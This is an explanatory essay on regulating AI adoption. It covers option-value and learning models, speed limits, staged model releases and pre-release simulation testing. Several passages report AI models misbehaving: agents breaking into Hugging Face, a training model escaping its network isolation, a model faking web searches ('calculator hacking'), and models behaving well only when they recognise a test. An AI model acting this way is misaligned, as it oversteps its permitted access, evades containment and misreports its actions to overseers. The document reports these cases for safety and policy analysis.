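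Sunset clauses are harder to ignore than review dates, but lawmakers can renew a rule without examining it closely. In 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the provision that the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden's leaks made the programme public in 2013. When the provision expired in 2015, its supporters needed a new vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

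The expiry date mattered in 2015 because opponents finally had evidence to use. At earlier renewals, the public knew nothing about the programme. A sunset clause in an AI law could have the same weakness if only the developer has the main evidence of a system's failures. Xavier proposes requiring every review to cover incidents, near misses, model updates and dependence on suppliers, which would make it harder for officials to renew a rule out of habit.

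Each review also gives lobbyists another chance. A software company can pay people to attend every hearing, while most benefit claimants don't know that a hearing is taking place. If a claimant's right to appeal to a human expired every three years, its defenders would have to win every renewal to keep it. It is safer to let protections for scattered groups continue by default and make special treatment for companies expire, as Colorado did with its grace period. Lobbying doesn't depend on review dates, though. Colorado's legislators rewrote the state's first law even though it had no expiry date forcing them to reopen it.

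Companies can reasonably object that they can't plan if the rules keep changing, and investors also value legal certainty. But a fixed date didn't give them much certainty in Europe, where the high-risk deadline was changed in its final week. Companies can prepare more easily for a review on a known date than for an emergency amendment. Lawmakers can help by limiting frequent reviews to details such as thresholds, and by giving notice before a change applies.

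Long notice periods are risky if AI is changing quickly. If a rule takes effect a year after the decision, time horizons could grow 3.3 to 8 times in between. Kolt and colleagues compare early intervention in AI to closing borders in a pandemic, which works much better before the disease has spread. A year's notice may be reasonable for new paperwork, but a rule on a dangerous capability that is already spreading could take effect too late to help.

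## What waiting and reversibility are worth

A review does little good if the agency can't change the contract it has signed. In the regret table, the one-year pilot did well because the agency could leave after a year, though the supplier charged extra for that right. Economists have methods for calculating how much such a right is worth and when it is better to start small or not start at all. Those who have applied these methods to AI disagree about how fast to adopt it, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

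### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to build on unspoilt land. Developers who flood a valley can't restore it, but if they wait, they can still flood it later. Someone who expects to learn more about what the valley is worth should therefore be more reluctant to build than average costs and benefits suggest, even if she doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry, a French economist, independently reached a similar result that year.

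For a simple choice between deciding now and deciding later, the option value is:

option value = E[max(V, 0)] − max(E[V], 0)

V is the unknown yield from going ahead, and E means the average over the possibilities. The first term is the value of choosing after learning V, and the second is the value of choosing now. Suppose the benefits agency thinks a system is equally likely to gain £30 million or lose £20 million. If it signs now, it gains £5 million on average. If it could learn which outcome to expect first, it would sign only in the good case and gain £15 million on average. The option value is the £10 million difference, so the agency should wait if waiting costs less than that.

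Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Companies usually learn to invest whenever the expected return exceeds the cost. Dixit and Pindyck showed that this rule is wrong if the company can't get its money back and could invest later instead, because investing now uses up the option to wait. The expected return has to exceed the cost by at least the value of that option. The agency in the example may therefore be right not to sign, even though the system makes £5 million on average.

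Waiting would not help the agency if it could cancel at no cost, because it could sign today and learn as the work proceeds. Waiting also would not help if the agency learned nothing in the meantime, because it would face the same uncertainty a year later.

### Learning about harm by using AI

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks waiting may teach very little. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), he argues that if people learn about AI's harms only from real use, this generally favours faster adoption. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary for general readers, the usual case for caution is then "turned on its head".

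Gans's model, set out in full in a review draft of the article (Gans 2024), has two periods. In each one, a planner who cares about society as a whole chooses how widely to use AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. With probability μ, AI is harmful, and each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the level of use, so using AI at 40% of full scale gives a 40% chance of finding out. The model counts damage even if nobody notices it. The planner values the second period slightly less than the first, by a discount factor δ.

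Suppose b = 1, d = 3, μ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9. A unit of use then yields 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 on average, so AI would barely be worth using if nobody learned anything.

Suppose first that the planner can undo adoption at no cost. Full use in the first period yields 0.1 on average and is certain to reveal any harm. If AI is harmless, the planner carries on and gains 1 in the second period. If it is harmful, she stops and gets nothing:

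0.1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0) = 0.73

If she doesn't use AI at all in the first period, she learns nothing and faces the same gamble in the second:

0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

Now suppose she can't undo adoption. If she begins with full use and AI is harmful, she loses 2 in the second period as well:

0.1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 3)) = 0.19

This is no better than taking the average gamble of 0.1 twice. She still finds out whether AI is harmful, but she can't do anything about it.

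She can do better by starting with part of the economy. Let x be the scale of use in the first period. If AI is harmless, she expands to full use and gains 1. If it is harmful and she hasn't noticed, which has probability 0.3(1 − x), she also expands to full use and loses 2. If it is harmful and she has noticed, which has probability 0.3x, she is stuck at x and loses 2x. Altogether:

value = 0.1x + 0.9 × [0.7 − 0.6(1 − x) − 0.6x²]

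value = 0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x²

This is highest, at 0.28, when x = 0.64 / 1.08, or about 59%. A partial start gives the planner a fair chance of discovering harm, and leaves her with less harm if she discovers any.

Being able to undo adoption is therefore worth 0.73 − 0.28 = 0.45, more than four times the average benefit from a period of full use. This accounts for most of the benefit of adopting early.

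The best first step also depends on how likely harm is:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best start if the planner can undo it | Best start if she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Below 21% | Full use | Full use |
| 21% to 37% | Full use | Partial use |
| 37% to 49% | Full use | None |
| Above 49% | None | None |

When the probability that AI proves harmful is above 33%, using it does more harm than good on average. A planner who can reverse course should still use it fully up to 49%, because the first period shows her whether to continue. At 40%, for instance, she expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but what she learns is worth 0.54.

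These figures follow from the value that the planner maximises in Gans's draft. Some of the solutions printed in the draft don't follow from that value, and would give 77% instead of 59% for the best partial start and 90% instead of 49% for the last limit in the table. The mistakes don't affect his general argument.

### When leaving has a price

Most real commitments fall between these extremes, because the agency can leave but has to pay an exit cost. This is easy to add to the model. Let k be the cost of undoing one unit of use after discovering harm. The value becomes:

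value = 0.09 + 0.64x − 0.27kx²

| Exit cost k | Best first step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full use | 0.73 |
| 1 | Full use | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 79% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.28 |

At an exit cost of 2, leaving is as bad as staying, so the decision is in effect irreversible. Full use remains the best start until the exit cost, k, reaches about 1.2. So if full use of the software would save the benefits agency £10 million a period before any harm, and the other figures hold, the agency should adopt it fully as long as leaving would cost less than about £12 million. If leaving would cost more, it should start with some of its claims. The exact limit depends on the invented numbers, but the agency doesn't need a free exit to justify moving quickly.

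It could also reduce the damage. Suppose it kept paying housing benefit while a claimant appealed, and this lowered d from 3 to 2. Full use would then be the best start even without any way out, and its value would be 0.76. A free exit would raise the value to 1.03, so the right to leave would be worth only 0.27. Gans concludes more generally that the more a planner invests in limiting harm, the less she gains from learning about it early.

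Reversing a commitment also requires an alternative to switch to. Gans cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of reactor and made it hard to switch later to designs that might have been safer or more efficient. If one kind of AI gets far enough ahead, a regulator who discovers that it is harmful may find no good substitute. Gans therefore wants governments to fund other kinds of AI before anyone knows whether they will be needed. By that reasoning, some of the money would be well spent even if the leading kind turned out to be safe, just as an insurance premium isn't wasted when the house doesn't burn down.

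### Learning about harm by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT assume the opposite, that society learns about a technology's harm as time passes, however little it uses the technology.

To see how much this matters, keep Gans's two periods and the same numbers, but suppose that time alone reveals harm with probability 0.6. If the planner waits, there is a 70% chance that AI is harmless, and she then gains 1. There is a 30% × 40% = 12% chance that it is harmful and nobody has noticed, and she then loses 2. Otherwise she never adopts it:

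0.9 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.12 × 2) = 0.41

If she can't undo adoption, each unit of early use brings 0.1 now but adds an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.32 later, from being stuck with AI she then knows is harmful. So any early use makes her worse off. If she can undo it, she should start now, because she will learn the same amount whether or not she waits, and waiting would forgo the early benefits.

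| How harm comes to light | Can the planner undo adoption? | No early use | Full early use | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through use | Yes | 0.09 | 0.73 | Full use |
| Through use | No | 0.09 | 0.19 | 59%, worth 0.28 |
| With time | Yes | 0.41 | 0.51 | Full use |
| With time | No | 0.41 | 0.19 | None |

The planner has the same hopes and fears about AI in every row, yet her best initial level of use ranges from none to full. People who argue about the pace of adoption often argue about how dangerous AI is. Even if they agreed completely about the danger, they could still disagree about the pace if one expected to learn from laboratory tests and the other only from experience.

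When adoption is irreversible, forgoing early use is better than full early use as long as there is more than about a 19% chance that waiting would reveal the harm. The right to leave is also worth less here, 0.10 instead of 0.45, because the planner can get most of the information without committing herself.

Acemoglu and Lensman's own model covers a whole economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will lead to a disaster, meaning that it proves to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to 3% after 40.

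A sector should switch to the new technology when its gain this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the size of the loss. Under this rule, adoption begins slowly and then speeds up. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60. By the paper's formula, the first sectors would switch after about 18 years in the first case and about nine in the second, so the faster-improving technology should start spreading sooner but take longer to reach every sector.

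In Acemoglu and Lensman's (2024) model, a better technology takes longer to adopt because they assume that damage grows along with capability. When they hold the damage constant in their *Online Appendix*, adoption is much quicker, and faster improvement speeds it up further. Assuming that damage grows is reasonable for cyberattacks or disinformation, which become more dangerous as AI improves. It fits the benefits agency less well, since a more capable system should wrongly refuse fewer claims.

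The 40- and 60-year figures are too uncertain to plan around. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their parameter values are hugely uncertain, and their model works only if the technology improves more slowly than the discount rate, which is 4% a year in the example. It therefore can't represent the explosive growth that some AI forecasters expect. The long delay also depends on society being able to learn about harm without using the technology. If harm came to light only through use, society would learn nothing in the first 18 years of the slower case, and the chance of disaster would still be 20% after that time.

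### Which harms a trial can reveal

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. This is true of some harms. For example, before an AI model is released to millions of people, a security team can test whether it helps write malicious software. Gans accepts that testing before release works for medicines and building materials, which behave in use much as they do in the laboratory.

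He thinks it works less well when AI changes how people behave. A short trial in schools might show that a chatbot demotivates students because teachers can no longer assess their work properly, but not show its long-term value as a tutor. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial but change how people behave once everybody uses it. The benefits agency could run the software on old claims to see whether it misreads doctors' letters, but that wouldn't show whether caseworkers would stop reading the drafts, or whether applicants would start writing whatever the software seemed to reward.

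Gans's assumption that the chance of discovery equals the scale of use seems too pessimistic for common faults. If the software wrongly refuses one claim in a hundred and somebody checks every decision, a trial of 300 claims has a 95% chance of catching at least one wrongful refusal. Those 300 claims are 0.3% of a year's work for an agency that handles 100,000 claims a year. One wrongful refusal wouldn't prove that the software did more harm than good, so a real trial would have to be larger, but it could still be a small share of the agency's claims.

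If a very small trial had a 95% chance of revealing harm, the plan would be worth about 0.60 even if later adoption were irreversible, more than twice the 0.28 from the best partial start. The agency has little reason to either wait or rush when a small trial would probably reveal the fault.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build a policy around such trials. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an AI system immediately or must test it in a sandbox, then uses the results of any test to decide whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it. In their model, this policy gives the best possible outcome for society. A tax on harm doesn't, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them expects. Gans makes a similar practical recommendation in *The Right Way to Regulate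 AI* (2024), a commentary that favours small-scale experiments over a pause in development.

Faults that appear only at scale are harder to plan for, and the planner may learn about them from both time and use. Neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman work out this case, but Gans's numbers can be extended to it. Suppose adoption is irreversible, time alone has a 30% chance of revealing harm, and use adds an independent chance. The best initial level of adoption then falls from 59% to 42%, and it reaches zero once the chance from time alone rises to about 60%.

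### A speed limit on AI

A planner who could set the scale of AI directly would need no other policy, but in practice companies decide how fast to scale it up. They often know more about the technology than the regulator does, and they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies in this position adopt it too quickly. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know the likely damage in every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others free to use it.

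Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a regulator who doesn't know what the company might learn. They look for the policy that does best when the company learns in whatever way is worst for society. A fixed fee combined with a hard quota achieves this. The company pays once to take part and can then develop the technology up to the quota at no further charge. Because the fee doesn't rise with each step, it gives the company no extra reason to stop or continue, so the company responds fully to any bad news. The company must stop at the quota even if the news is good.

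The quota guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a supplier will keep expanding as long as it puts the chance of serious harm below 40%, while society would want it to stop at anything above 20%. If each quiet year leaves the supplier's estimate at 35%, it will keep expanding until a disaster happens. A tax on each step changes how optimistic the supplier must be to continue, but its estimate could still stay just below the new threshold. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard quota, there may be no limit to how bad the outcome is. Rare disasters are especially dangerous because people become more hopeful when none occur.

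Koh and Sanguanmoo's newer paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), adds learning by waiting. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose herself, given what she knows and expects to learn, and resets it as evidence arrives. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. In a simplified version with Gans's numbers, the cap would be 59% in the first period. In the second, it would rise to 100% if no harm had appeared and stay at 59% otherwise.

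The cap stops a company from going too fast. The regulator can leave a slower company alone, even without knowing its reasons, because Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company is more willing to take risks than society, either because it captures more of the gains or because others suffer more of the harm. So any news bad enough to make the company hold back would make society want to hold back too. For example, a supplier that heard from its other customers about wrongful refusals might pause below the cap to keep its options open, and the regulator would benefit from what the supplier knows without having to find it out.

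Their first theorem is that no other system of taxes, subsidies or caps has a better worst case, whatever the company learns and whatever its appetite for risk. Their second is about whether the regulator will keep to the policy. A policy is time-consistent if its maker will still want to follow it when the time comes. A promise never to raise a cap is not time-consistent, because the regulator will want to break it as soon as the technology looks safe, and the company can predict this.

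Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways a policy can fail. The company may speed up or slow down just to influence future rules. The regulator may learn that a danger she was guarding against is impossible, which makes the old rule needlessly strict. Or the technology may advance so far that she no longer gains anything by enforcing the rule. An adaptive speed limit avoids all three, since at each point the cap is what she would choose anyway. They prove in their second theorem that this limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best worst case.

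This is a strong result, and it rests on strong assumptions:

- There is only one company.
- Nobody can reduce the scale of the technology once it has grown.
- The technology is either good or harmful. More of it is always better in the first case and always worse in the second.
- The regulator can see how far the company has gone and can enforce the cap.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and both start with the same estimate of the risk.
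- For the second theorem, the technology can take only a finite number of levels.

The second assumption, that adoption can't be undone, matters most for the benefits agency. It is plausible for knowledge of how to build something, which can't be taken back once it has spread, but a claims system is easier to remove. If the agency could undo adoption for free, capping first-period adoption at 59% would cut the value in Gans's model from 0.73 to 0.47, because the agency would lose early benefits and learn more slowly.

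The term "worst case" can also mislead, because the policy protects against anything the company might know or want but still depends on the regulator's own estimate of how likely AI is to be harmful. With Gans's numbers and irreversible adoption, a regulator who puts the chance at 20% would allow full use immediately, and one who puts it at 40% would allow none. Forecasters disagree about AI by much more than 20 percentage points. A speed limit therefore doesn't remove deep uncertainty, but it gives the regulator a regular occasion to correct her estimate.

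Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them has taught people a lot. They wrote this in the version dated June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator should recalculate the cap after news like that, whether or not the break-in counts as significant harm.

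### What the models leave out

All these models add benefits and damage together, as if the same people received both. A tenant who loses her home after a wrongful refusal gets almost nothing from the money that taxpayers save. An agency could give her losses more weight by choosing a larger d, but this is a political judgement that no experiment will settle.

The models also assume that a planner who discovers harm will act on it. But officials who have defended the system in public or promised the savings to the finance ministry may not. If the agency stopped only half the time after finding harm, full use with a free exit would be worth 0.46 instead of 0.73. This loss, which won't appear in any contract, is as large as the loss from an exit cost of 1.

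The most serious omission is rivals. In each model, the opportunity remains after the wait, and nobody else moves in the meantime. A company that would slow down on bad news if it were alone may keep going because a competitor won't stop, which weakens the case for leaving it free below a speed limit. A government's cap on its own companies also doesn't apply to those in other countries. In the case where time reveals harm and adoption is irreversible, waiting was worth 0.41 and full early use 0.19. If waiting let a rival take more than about 54% of the later gains, adopting at once would be better.

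## Releasing an AI model in stages

Economic models of gradual expansion represent the scale of AI as a single number, but a developer releasing an AI model can expand at least five things in steps.

| What the developer expands | Example |
|---|---|
| Model size | OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 first and the largest nine months later |
| Users | OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners before the public |
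| Permitted uses | Anthropic blocked cybersecurity tasks in Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model |
| Autonomy | A coding agent must at first ask a person before every risky action, and later only before some |
| Geography | The first GPT-5.6 partners were all based in the United States |

Limiting who can use a model hides different faults from limiting its features. If 20 trusted companies get a model with every feature switched on, the developer learns what it can do but little about how strangers would misuse it. Releasing the model to everyone with the risky features blocked shows how strangers use it, but the developer doesn't learn about the blocked features. Relaxing two limits at once saves time but makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

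### How a gate works

Before a stage begins, the developer should settle how many people may use the model and for what, how long to watch them, what counts as passing, and who decides. The supplier of the benefits agency's claims software might set this gate, with illustrative figures:

| Part of the gate | The supplier's choice |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Three agencies, with caseworkers signing every decision |
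| Observation period | At least 60 days and at least 30,000 drafts |
| Pass criteria | No wrongful refusal reaches an applicant, and the supplier has explained every serious alert |
| Who decides | The head of safety, whose pay doesn't depend on sales |

The observation period includes a minimum number of drafts because 60 quiet days prove little if hardly anyone used the software.

A gate is safer than a trigger when people are slow to act, because the model stays at its current stage until someone approves the next one. With a trigger, the rollout continues unless someone responds. But a delayed release costs the developer money every day, so the person in charge of the gate will be under constant pressure to approve the next stage.

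### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue text in fairly convincing prose. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it released only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

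OpenAI couldn't reverse any of these steps, because it published the models themselves and anyone could keep a copy. The plan also depended on nobody else releasing an equivalent. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own reconstruction of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now keep their strongest models on their own servers and let customers use them over the internet, so they can restrict access later as well as widen it. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, mainly so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools.

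After a restricted stage, a developer can release different versions of a model to different groups. Anthropic's next release, in June, used one model for two products. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, was for a smaller group, according to TechCentral, a South African site relaying Reuters.

### GPT-5.6 and the June executive order

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the national security risks of advanced AI. It asked officials and companies to agree on a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Within days, OpenAI promised to comply,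 Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*.

GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework was. The series included Sol, a flagship model strong at coding, biology and cybersecurity, and two cheaper models. OpenAI briefed the government on what the models could do, and the government asked it to begin with a limited release. On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview to a small group of partners, which Bloomberg put at 20. The partners were based in the United States, but their employees abroad could also use the models.

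Press accounts differ on how much control the government had. NDTV Profit, relaying Bloomberg, reported that officials had approved the partners' names. TechCentral and The New Indian Express, relaying AFP, reported only that OpenAI had shared the names with officials.

OpenAI followed the process but objected to it. It called the preview a short-term step towards wider availability and argued that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

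The framework took longer to settle. In late July, Hess (2026) described it as nearly finished in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, but wrote that it was unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. In August, an official said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the White House still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't check whether it answered Hess's questions.

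The White House then turned towards self-regulation. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord promising internal controls, an independent auditor and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. A new federal task force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due at the beginning of February 2027.

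### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but initially withheld it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Trusted cybersecurity defenders got access first. Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan were to follow, with no date for everyone else.

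On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Consumer access included subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan as well as the top plan (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*). The restricted stage had lasted 13 days, as long as GPT-5.6's preview.

Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) reports that Google removed Argon from its main app on 18 November, when a newer model took its place. If so, consumers could use it there for 36 days. A developer that replaces its models this quickly has little time to observe each one, and what Google learned from Argon's early users may not apply to the replacement.

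### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a fuller system. It divides a model's life into three stages, each relying on different protections, and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
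| Internal use | In employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet and OpenAI's own code | Training the model to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| External use | Among customers and the public | The same training, filters, and investigation of suspicious users |

OpenAI regards the move from research to internal use as a major change in risk, because a model outside isolated systems can affect the systems the company runs on. Before internal use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model would have behaved. Before public release, the company runs more safety tests, including tests by outsiders for its most capable models, and reviews any alerts from the internal stage again.

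This order of stages assumes that risk grows as more people gain access, but a model can also do harm without being released. The July break-in at Hugging Face was carried out mainly by a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a careful public rollout would not have helped Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since cut its training systems off from the internet, but on 20 September a model in training got round the barrier and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a full account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

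The company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That won't help if people again spend most of the time deciding whether to give the order. OpenAI also wants a gate within the research stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.

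OpenAI still decides for itself whether a model can move to the next stage. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. For models at the highest risk level, safeguards must also be in place during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach that level.

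ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's unreleased models and safeguards from inside the company. They can publish their findings, which should make a careless decision harder to hide, but the article doesn't mention any power to stop a release.

### What a small stage can prove

Suppose a preview produces 10,000 uses and no incident. If each use has the same chance p of causing an incident, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

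(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 / n

For 10,000 uses, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, the preview would probably have produced at least one incident. But a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 360,000 incidents if the public then used the model 1.2 billion times. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the preview doesn't rule out 360,000.

| Uses without an incident | Upper bound on the rate | Incidents this allows in 1.2 billion uses |
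|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,600 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 36 |

Lowering the bound to a single incident would take 3.6 billion uses without an incident, three times as many uses as in the public release itself. A small stage therefore can't show that rare disasters won't happen, but it can reveal common faults, as the trial of 300 claims did.

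The calculation assumes somebody notices every incident. If reviewers catch only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. A fault that causes damage months later, such as a hidden weakness in code the model wrote, may not be visible in a 13-day preview, however many people take part.

### Why early users may mislead

The calculation also depends on early users resembling later ones. A developer usually picks partners it trusts, and they tend to be skilled, well staffed and careful. They are unlikely to attempt fraud or to rely on the model for urgent medical advice. Anyone who plans to misuse the model has good reason to behave until it is widely available.

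Uses by the same partner are also not independent. If a company runs the same kind of task 500 times, the last few hundred runs add little information. Statisticians have a rough correction for this:

effective number of uses = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of uses per partner, and r is how similar a partner's uses are in whether they cause an incident, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 20 partners, 500 uses each and an r of 0.05, the 10,000 uses provide as much information as about 385 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 78 in 10,000.

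A developer can reduce this problem by choosing early users who differ from one another. The claims supplier would learn more from 300 claims at each of ten agencies than from 3,000 at one, especially if the ten included a small rural office with old records. The supplier could also pay people to attack the software, since trusted partners won't.

### Simulating a release before it happens

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the old model's last reply and had the new model write its own. Another AI model then checked the new replies for misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast.

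They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before seeing the results, though they had revised the method after the model's release. For earlier models, they made the forecasts in hindsight.

When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time on the same categories. The simulation's forecasts of the rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

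For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers had expected it to do better. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The simulation was more useful where rates changed a lot, with more accurate forecasts in 8 of 11 such categories. Catching these large changes matters most for a gate, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will have them.

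The simulation's largest error was in predicting the rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated system and the real one, which they expect to be fixable.

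OpenAI could have caught that mistake with a small public release. At the real rate, 10,000 replies to ordinary users would contain three or four cases of calculator hacking on average, with about a 97% chance of at least one. At the predicted rate, that chance would have been only 16%, so even a few cases would have been a sign that OpenAI's forecast was too low.

Models seldom recognise the simulation as a test, which is an advantage over traditional tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it recognised nearly all of the traditional tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could therefore pass the traditional ones and still misbehave after release.

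OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a failure would happen 6,000 times in 1.2 billion messages. Past conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities.

Agents that act on other systems are harder still to simulate, because letting an untested model change live files could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the systems' responses. When that model had enough information about the original work, its imitations were almost impossible to tell from real records. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar test for customer-service agents. The test ran 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and caught faults before customers saw them. But it used a mock version of any tool that could change a customer's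 records, so it did not test the agents' effects on the real systems.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Forecasts made from 100,000 public chat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from OpenAI's own recent data. A regulator could check a developer's forecasts this way without seeing its customers' conversations, but it would still need access to the unreleased model.

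### Who gets access first

A staged release gives some people a better tool than their competitors have. In June, OpenAI complained that the preview process kept its best models from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems. OpenAI didn't say which companies had been given access.

When a model is good at finding weaknesses in software, developers deliberately give some organisations access first so that defenders can make repairs before attackers can use the model. This is a strong argument for unequal access if the head start is long enough. A thirteen-day head start is short enough that most excluded companies lose little, but too short for many organisations to test and install a repair. A hospital outside the group may not even learn that it needs one. Developers could choose early users by a published rule, such as how many people depend on the software each user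 maintains, and share urgent findings with everyone affected.

Having the government choose is harder to defend. The GPT-5.6 request was formally voluntary, but two weeks earlier Washington had ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its newest models, which led Anthropic to suspend them, so OpenAI had an obvious reason not to refuse. Some people suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic for political reasons, and an unpublished framework does nothing to dispel that suspicion. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a generally favourable commentary on the September accord, objects that companies still can't tell when or on what grounds the government may intervene.

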